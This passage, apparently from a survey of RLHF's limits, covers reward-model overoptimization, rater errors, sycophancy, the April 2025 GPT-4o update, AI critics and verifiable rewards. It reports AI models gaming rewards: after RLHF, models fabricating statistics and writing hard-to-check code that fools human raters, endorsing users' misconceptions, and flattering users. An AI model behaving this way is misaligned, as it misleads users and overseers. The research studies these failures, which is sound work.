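Across all the proxies, with and without label errors, the fit for √(ln M) was between 0.947 and 0.992. It fitted best of the four formulas for the two larger proxies, but ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels contained errors. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that gains grow far more slowly than the amount of data, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount if gains follow ln M, and a little less than the one before if they follow √(ln M).

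The proof also doesn't fully explain the fit. In the theory, a comparison provides no information about answers outside the pairs. In the experiment, the test prompts and answers were all new, so the proxies could succeed only by learning general features of good answers. The gold rewards the researchers examined weren't normally distributed either. They also let each fitted curve start at any height, which makes a good fit easier to get. They used no human raters and trained no policies, but repeating the test with a simulation of the ideal RLHF solution gave similar results.

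### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of DPO's inventors, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

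As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When β allowed large changes, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest did better and showed little or no decline with IPO.

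A likely reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Training can lower both probabilities as long as it lowers the rejected answer's more, and researchers have often seen this happen. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including ones nobody compared. For DPO itself, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking answer pairs was a good indicator of the quality of its summaries. A developer who watches only these numbers could easily miss when training starts to do harm.

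### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty gives almost no protection if a reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006 nats. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than about 0.11.

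Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. When the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero, while their answers are no better than the starting model's. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the best policy's answers, in theory without limit.

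The researchers examined two open reward models, one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the other with 7 billion parameters. The rewards for ordinary chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for nonsense text that would get an unusually high score. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely for these models.

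Even when errors have light tails, quality can still decline as Gao and colleagues measured. The proof also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. If the features that fool a reward model also make an answer worse, as with the garbled Reddit summaries, more optimization can lower quality even though no single error is huge. A developer can at least prevent the catastrophic case by capping the reward.

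### Combining several reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the data's order. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. As in the OpenAI study, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward.

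With best-of-n, neither method led to overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the groups of reward models reduced overoptimization on their own, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

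Results on human preference data were less favorable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 25 reward models for each task and model size, five from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time. Combining models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining models from the same run, and both worked better than using a single model.

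But the groups did not catch mistakes that all their members made. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. Averaging models' scores helps less when their errors are correlated. If five models' errors are equally large and independent, averaging cuts the variance of the error to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and no number of models could bring it below 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the trained policy approaches the ideal one as the group grows only if the errors average out to zero. Models trained on the same comparisons inherit the same biases, so adding more models is a poor substitute for better data.

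### Collecting fresh comparisons

Another remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers, as Anthropic did in 2022. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing the same total distance d into k equal rounds. If each new reward model is as good near its own starting point as the first one was, the final gold reward is b × d × ln k higher than with a single round, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

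*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy's divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the last.

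The best approach was to train each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from the SFT model. Later reward models therefore had more data as well as newer data, so this approach can't show how much freshness alone contributed. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts, the same number as in the first round, also did much better than the first one. Fresh data therefore helps even when there isn't more of it, as Anthropic also found by comparing two equally large datasets.

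Continuing from the previous policy worked less well. Once a policy had learned to exploit a bad reward model, training it with a better reward model often failed to fix it, partly because its answers had become too uniform for training to discover good alternatives. Restarting avoids this problem but discards any useful changes from earlier rounds.

New comparisons can correct a reward model only as far as their labels are right. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the labels were right by definition, except for errors the researchers added deliberately. Human raters can also prefer an answer that merely looks good, and Gao and colleagues noted that their setup did not include this source of overoptimization. When raters make this mistake, more rounds of comparison would train the policy to match their mistaken preferences more closely.

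## The limits of what human raters can judge

On some tasks, raters have trouble telling a good answer from one that only looks good. The polite email they choose is usually close to what the user needs, but they may choose the worse of two long proofs or legal memos because its mistake is hard to find.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

According to Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and the raters OpenAI hired only for testing agreed on 77.3%. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. In an earlier project, OpenAI's own researchers agreed 73% of the time when they compared summaries.

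How much this disagreement matters depends on its cause. Suppose each rater picks the better answer with the same probability and raters make their mistakes independently. An agreement rate of 72.6% then means that each rater is right 83.6% of the time, because 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726. A majority vote removes most of these mistakes. But if the worse answer contains a false claim that only 30% of raters notice, and everyone else prefers that answer, adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose it.

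| Raters per comparison | Majority is right, with random mistakes | Majority is right, with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 30% |
| 3 | 93% | 22% |
| 5 | 97% | 16% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

A reward model learns from many comparisons of similar answers, so it works much like a vote. Random mistakes by raters narrow the gap between two scores but leave the better answer ahead, and more data makes the estimate of that gap more precise. If raters share a mistake that leads them to prefer the worse answer 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts that answer 0.85 points ahead, and more data confirms the wrong ranking.

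Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites evidence that majority votes on subjective questions can erase important differences between raters. A single score for all users has the same drawback.

The agreement rate can't separate these causes. If every rater believed the same false claim, they would agree 100% of the time. The rate is also a poor estimate of the best accuracy a reward model could reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts on each pair, and agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. But a model that always predicted the more popular choice would avoid the experts' random mistakes, and could match an individual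 expert up to 83% of the time if the disagreement was spread evenly over the pairs. The figure would fall to 71% only if the experts agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. Random disagreement therefore limits reward models less than the agreement rate suggests, and shared mistakes are the bigger problem.

### Factual errors in confident answers

Confident wording is one reason raters make the same mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models answer requests in different tones, including cautious and authoritative ones. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers more carefully themselves.

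| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No particular tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between their 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The difference between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is far too large to be chance, although the researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased.

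The crowdworkers' speed probably explains part of the result. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes on a pair. Their general impression of an answer also affected their judgments. When the researchers included an answer to a different question, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, though an off-topic statement can still be true.

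A separate group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score, which is closer to what a reward model learns from. Factual errors lowered this score much less than refusals did. More assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been through RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models were built on different base models. The largest model from Cohere, where two of the researchers worked, scored well with a humbler tone, so answers don't have to sound certain to get good scores.

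### More convincing wrong answers after RLHF

A fairer test of RLHF compares the same model before and after this training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison on two difficult tasks, using models of 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

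The researchers trained the reading model with PPO, once using a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question and once using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

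| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Mistaken judgments before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, raters approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the answers were barely more accurate. With the first reward model, the raters did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

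Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly, for example by making up statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so the students relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first test.

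Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and raters accepted far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary RLHF. The main cause was therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The time limit makes the effect larger than it would be in easier conditions. Few people could read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, and the raters were already wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF. The programming experiment only simulated RLHF, since its reward came from two fixed tests. The reading results are more convincing because the first reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit. They are good evidence that RLHF can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, but they don't show how often this happened in ChatGPT.

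### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for this in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness training data. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

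The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also favored explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were judging answers to a false belief supposedly held by someone else. A user who holds the belief may well be more likely to prefer the endorsement.

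Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and 55% of raters prefer an endorsement to a correction. The endorsement then scores 0.20 points higher. With β at 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 7.4, raising the share of endorsements from 20% to 65%. If 55% of raters preferred the correction instead, the share would fall to 3%. The direction of the raters' preference can therefore matter more than its size. The share also rises much less if the starting model almost never endorses the belief.

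The majority of raters doesn't always prefer the answer that agrees more with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. The last column of the table covers only invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where agreement is usually inappropriate.

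| Source of comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference in points | Difference for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so raters were often choosing sensibly. A reward model can still learn from those choices to favor agreement in general. Community Alignment drew on annotators in five countries and aimed to capture diverse values, while Arena visitors voted on answers to their own requests. How developers collect comparisons therefore seems to affect how much sycophancy they reward, although the three datasets also contain different questions and answers.

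Sycophancy also has causes other than RLHF. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues found that the training increased some forms of it. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of several responses from another model, two forms decreased. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests a more general explanation, that models revise their answers in response to any new information in the conversation and give too much weight to what the user asserts. When a source that seemed reliable contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. If this is right, training a model to resist its user could also make it worse at using information it should accept.

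### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw the problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

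The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automatic tests of skills and behavior generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to these testers' impressions and released the update.

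By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as OpenAI wanted. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials looked good.

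The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. If people like flattery enough to press the thumbs-up button, they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial. The episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI also caught the problem within days, partly through user feedback, so feedback that leads to a flawed reward model can still be useful to people who interpret it carefully.

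### AI critics

One response is to help the raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique other models' code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell a good critique from one that merely sounded good. The researchers then trained the critic with ordinary RLHF.

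CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, so more time alone would not have solved the problem. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also helped outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave supposedly flawless answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, since raters saw critiques only for answers where the critic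 had reported a problem.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone. They reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors without help. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether comparisons made with the critic's help would train a better chatbot. They warned that a critic might remove some human biases and add consistent ones of its own, which raters would share and more data couldn't fix.

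### Expert raters

Developers can also hire people who know the subject, but this is expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made about 3,070 judgments of answers to 30 legal tasks. The paper values their time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of answers. At the lawyers' rate, one comparison for each of the 33,207 prompts in InstructGPT's reward model data would cost about $525,000.

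Expertise is also narrow. In a small experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which they and an AI judge had disagreed about how relevant parts of an answer were. They could keep their own judgment or switch to the AI's, and they switched more often when the question was further from their specialty. This may have been sensible, because the AI's explanations sometimes clarified details they hadn't understood. But it also means that a developer who pays experts to judge answers slightly outside their field may end up collecting the AI judge's opinions instead of the experts' own.

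### Written principles and AI feedback

A cheaper option is to write down principles and have a language model judge answers by them. Anthropic introduced this approach, called Constitutional AI, in December 2022. For Claude 2, Anthropic used human comparisons to teach helpfulness and AI comparisons to teach harmlessness.

An AI judge can apply an instruction across far more comparisons than people could read, and even a short instruction can help. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers before the text that Claude 2's reward model was scoring. From a set of sampled answers, this version consistently chose less sycophantic ones than the ordinary reward model did. Much room for improvement remained. For the hardest misconceptions, they tested which answer a judge would pick from 4,096 written by a model instructed to be sycophantic. The ordinary reward model picked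 a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth did so about 25% of the time, presumably when no truthful answer was available.

Principles can also encourage the wrong behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading rules, then used the rules to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Rules that emphasized a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed it. The effect is small, especially since the researchers had searched for values likely to cause sycophancy. When they picked values at random, emphasizing some increased sycophancy and emphasizing others reduced it. Still, a developer who asks for a supportive assistant could get a somewhat more sycophantic one even if no human rater preferred it.

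### Where the limit applies

Low agreement among raters is a poor guide to where their judgment fails, because a subtle legal error that every rater misses produces no disagreement. The experts who compared research reports agreed more on law (0.50) and science (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement about the arts largely reflects taste, and a chatbot can deal with it by asking what the user wants.

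The limit matters most when checking an answer takes more time than raters have or requires knowledge they lack. A made-up citation is a simple example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer with real sources from one that just looks sourced, and that raters usually skip this costly step. Looking up one reference takes a few minutes, so the limit here is mostly money. An experienced programmer may not find a subtle flaw in a long program even in 50 minutes.

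Most of what RLHF improved in 2022 was much easier to judge. Anyone can see whether a model has started the story it was asked for or written another list of assignments, and whether it has kept to two paragraphs. As models improve, fewer of their remaining mistakes are this obvious. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. Developers can replace raters with automatic checks for mathematics and much of programming, but rarely for medical advice, legal analysis or research reports. Users who rely on a chatbot for these are often no better able than the raters to notice a mistake.

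## Returns to larger models, more data and automatic rewards

If policies learn to exploit reward models and raters miss subtle mistakes, developers should see diminishing returns from spending more on RLHF. Meta, Zhipu AI and ByteDance each trained enough large models between 2023 and 2025 to check whether this happens.

### Meta's five rounds of RLHF

For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected far more human comparisons than OpenAI had for InstructGPT. It stopped buying written demonstrations after 27,540. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, so it put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

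Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Over 14 weekly batches, they made 1,418,091 comparisons of helpfulness and safety. The first batch contained 5,561 and the last 249,356.

Meta used the comparisons to train progressively better reward models, and used those to train five successive RLHF versions of the chatbot. Until the fourth version, it used a simple method called rejection sampling. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the chatbot learned to imitate it. Meta then followed rejection sampling with PPO.

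Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round, in scores from Meta's own reward models. These scores probably overstate the gains in later rounds, because Llama 2 was trained directly to raise them. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the latest version won more than 60% of the time. Human raters favored Llama 2 by a smaller margin. On about 4,000 prompts, they preferred its largest chatbot 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, Llama 2 won about 53% of the time. The prompts included no coding or reasoning.

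Meta checked for overoptimization by also scoring answers with a second reward model, trained on more varied public data. The two models' scores had not diverged, and the team suspected that regular retraining on fresh comparisons had helped. The chatbot's third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhymes, apparently because it had learned only from the second version's answers. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data solved the problem.

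The reward models were still becoming more accurate when Meta stopped collecting data. But the comparisons were getting harder, because as the chatbot improved, annotators increasingly found the two answers almost equally good. Meta's final helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7%, little better than chance, when the annotator was unsure or saw a negligible difference.

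### Larger models and more samples

Hou and colleagues tested more directly how much extra computing power helps. They trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, and varied the size of the reward model, the number of prompts, and the number of answers the policy wrote per prompt during training. The table shows results for the smallest policy. The average covers mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

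| Training | Reward model's parameters | Answers per prompt | Competition mathematics | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | None | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| SFT, then PPO | 9 billion | 4 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| SFT, then PPO | 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| SFT, then PPO | 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 53.6 |

With the larger reward model, generating four times as many answers raised the average by 0.1 points. Most of the benefit came from increasing the number of answers from one to four, and Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of open-ended chat, 16 answers per prompt gave clearly worse results than fewer.

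More prompts didn't help much either. The team collected over 200,000, and the reward kept rising as the policy trained on them, but scores on mathematics and programming rose quickly at first and then barely changed. Replacing PPO with GRPO, the variant that compares answers to the same prompt, made little difference.

The larger reward model helped with reasoning, but the smaller one was clearly better for open-ended chat. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model had learned the noise in people's preferences as well as the preferences themselves. This explanation is consistent with what happens when raters make mistakes, but a comparison of two reward models on one chat test can't establish the cause.

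Their most discouraging result was that RLHF helped larger policies less. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, RLHF raised the average score on three reasoning tests by 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter one. If this trend continued, RLHF would matter less as base models grew.

Large models start with higher scores, so they have fewer mistakes left to correct. The small policy began with an average of about 32% on the three tests, so a gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. A gain of 1.9 points would remove the same share from a model that began at about 71%. That would have been a very high starting score on these tests in 2024, so having fewer errors to correct probably explains only part of the decline in gains.

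The reward model's limits could also help explain why larger policies gained less. It was trained on a fixed set of answers and scored a policy several times its size, which might make mistakes that the reward model could not detect. Gains still shrank as the policy grew when the researchers used other reward models, including one with 200 billion parameters, so the reward model's size is not the whole explanation. Unlike Meta and Anthropic, the researchers did not collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers in any of these experiments.

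The study is also only partly about human preferences. About 60% of the reward model's training data was mathematics and code, labeled by whether the answer was correct. On these problems, the policy then trained against the reward model's predictions of correctness, even where a program could have checked the answer.

Some of the plateau came from inefficient training. Using the reward model to pick the best of N answers raised scores considerably more than training the policy with PPO on N answers per prompt, so the reward model could identify better answers than the policy learned to write. The reward model also kept improving with more data. For mathematics, new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones, and accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

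### Better prompts at ByteDance

A team at ByteDance got no benefit from a much larger increase in data. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million prompts to the original one million, but their policy's overall score stayed at 37.7. During training, the score peaked after about 3,500 steps and then fell.

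The researchers examined the scores on the new prompts to find out why. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference, which was a correct solution for reasoning problems and the best of several SFT answers for other tasks. On about 90% of the new prompts, it scored the policy's answer above the reference. When people read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse and contained patterns that inflated the score. This happened more often as scores rose.

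Different tasks in the same training run used different rewards, which gives some idea of how long each kind remained useful.

| Source of the reward | How long test scores kept improving |
|---|---|
| Automatic check, such as running the code | Throughout training |
| Reward model with a correct solution for comparison | Until about step 2,800 |
| Reward model with a good SFT answer for comparison | Until about step 2,100, then they fell |

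The tasks also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But the order is what the theory of overoptimization predicts, since a reward with fewer mistakes takes longer to exploit.

The team then kept only the tenth of the new prompts on which the policy scored lowest, reasoning that these were hard and that the policy had not yet found a way to exploit the reward model on them. It also began training with programming tasks, then added mathematics and later everything else, which put the tasks with the most reliable rewards first.

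On a harder set of tests, the new approach raised the score from 23.9 to 25.1 for a model with about 25 billion parameters and from 34.0 to 35.4 for one with about 150 billion. In human ratings of the larger model, the overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6. The gain was clearest in science and mathematics, at 3.9 points. Creative writing gained 2.5 points and instruction following 1.6, but either gain could be due to chance. Keeping a fifth or half of the new prompts instead of a tenth gave worse results, so useful prompts were evidently scarce.

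These gains are small, but they came on top of ordinary RLHF and were no smaller for the larger model, which is some evidence that the plateau in such experiments depends on the recipe. This doesn't contradict the decline that Hou and colleagues measured, because they compared RLHF with SFT rather than one RLHF recipe with another.

Shen and colleagues also noticed that their RLHF policy was only about as good as taking five answers from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The square-root bound allowed much more improvement, provided the reward stayed accurate.

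### Rewards from automatic checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and any other receives 0, sometimes with a small bonus for using the right format.

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. The method became famous through reasoning models. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and, as Hou and colleagues pointed out, did not disclose how it had trained the model, though researchers generally credit large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training procedure that others could copy. It trained one version of its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model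 without SFT. According to *CAPE* (2025), simple rules for checking mathematics and code were enough to produce long chains of reasoning without preference learning.

DeepSeek used GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each problem, for example eight. The program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

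A reliable check removes the main obstacle to further optimization, so developers can continue until the policy is always right. The necessary change can be small. Suppose the starting model solves a problem with probability p. The closest policy that always solves it keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the starting model is −ln p, which is 0.69 nats if the starting model succeeds half the time and 4.6 nats if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

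The gains were large, equivalent by Epoch AI's central estimate to about ten times the pretraining compute.

An automatic check gives full credit for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and weak software tests reward programs that pass them but don't work, as happened in the experiment with student programmers. Checking also requires a known answer or a set of tests for every training problem. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that methods that work well in mathematics and coding are hard to extend to open-ended subjects.

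Preference training is therefore still useful. R1-Zero did very well on a difficult mathematics contest, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, as Wen, Liu and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Its reward had not favored clear writing. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on examples of readable reasoning. ByteDance kept a preference-based reward for creative writing and role-play, and the NVIDIA and Amazon recipes of 2026 still use RLHF to improve conversation. Such recipes use people's preferences mostly for requests that a program can't grade.

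### Whether the training adds abilities

The success of reasoning models revived the question of elicitation, this time for a much more powerful kind of training. Researchers usually address it with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

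| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Someone who asks once is much better off with the trained model, but that model can no longer solve one of the two problems that the base model can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics and science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training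 problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

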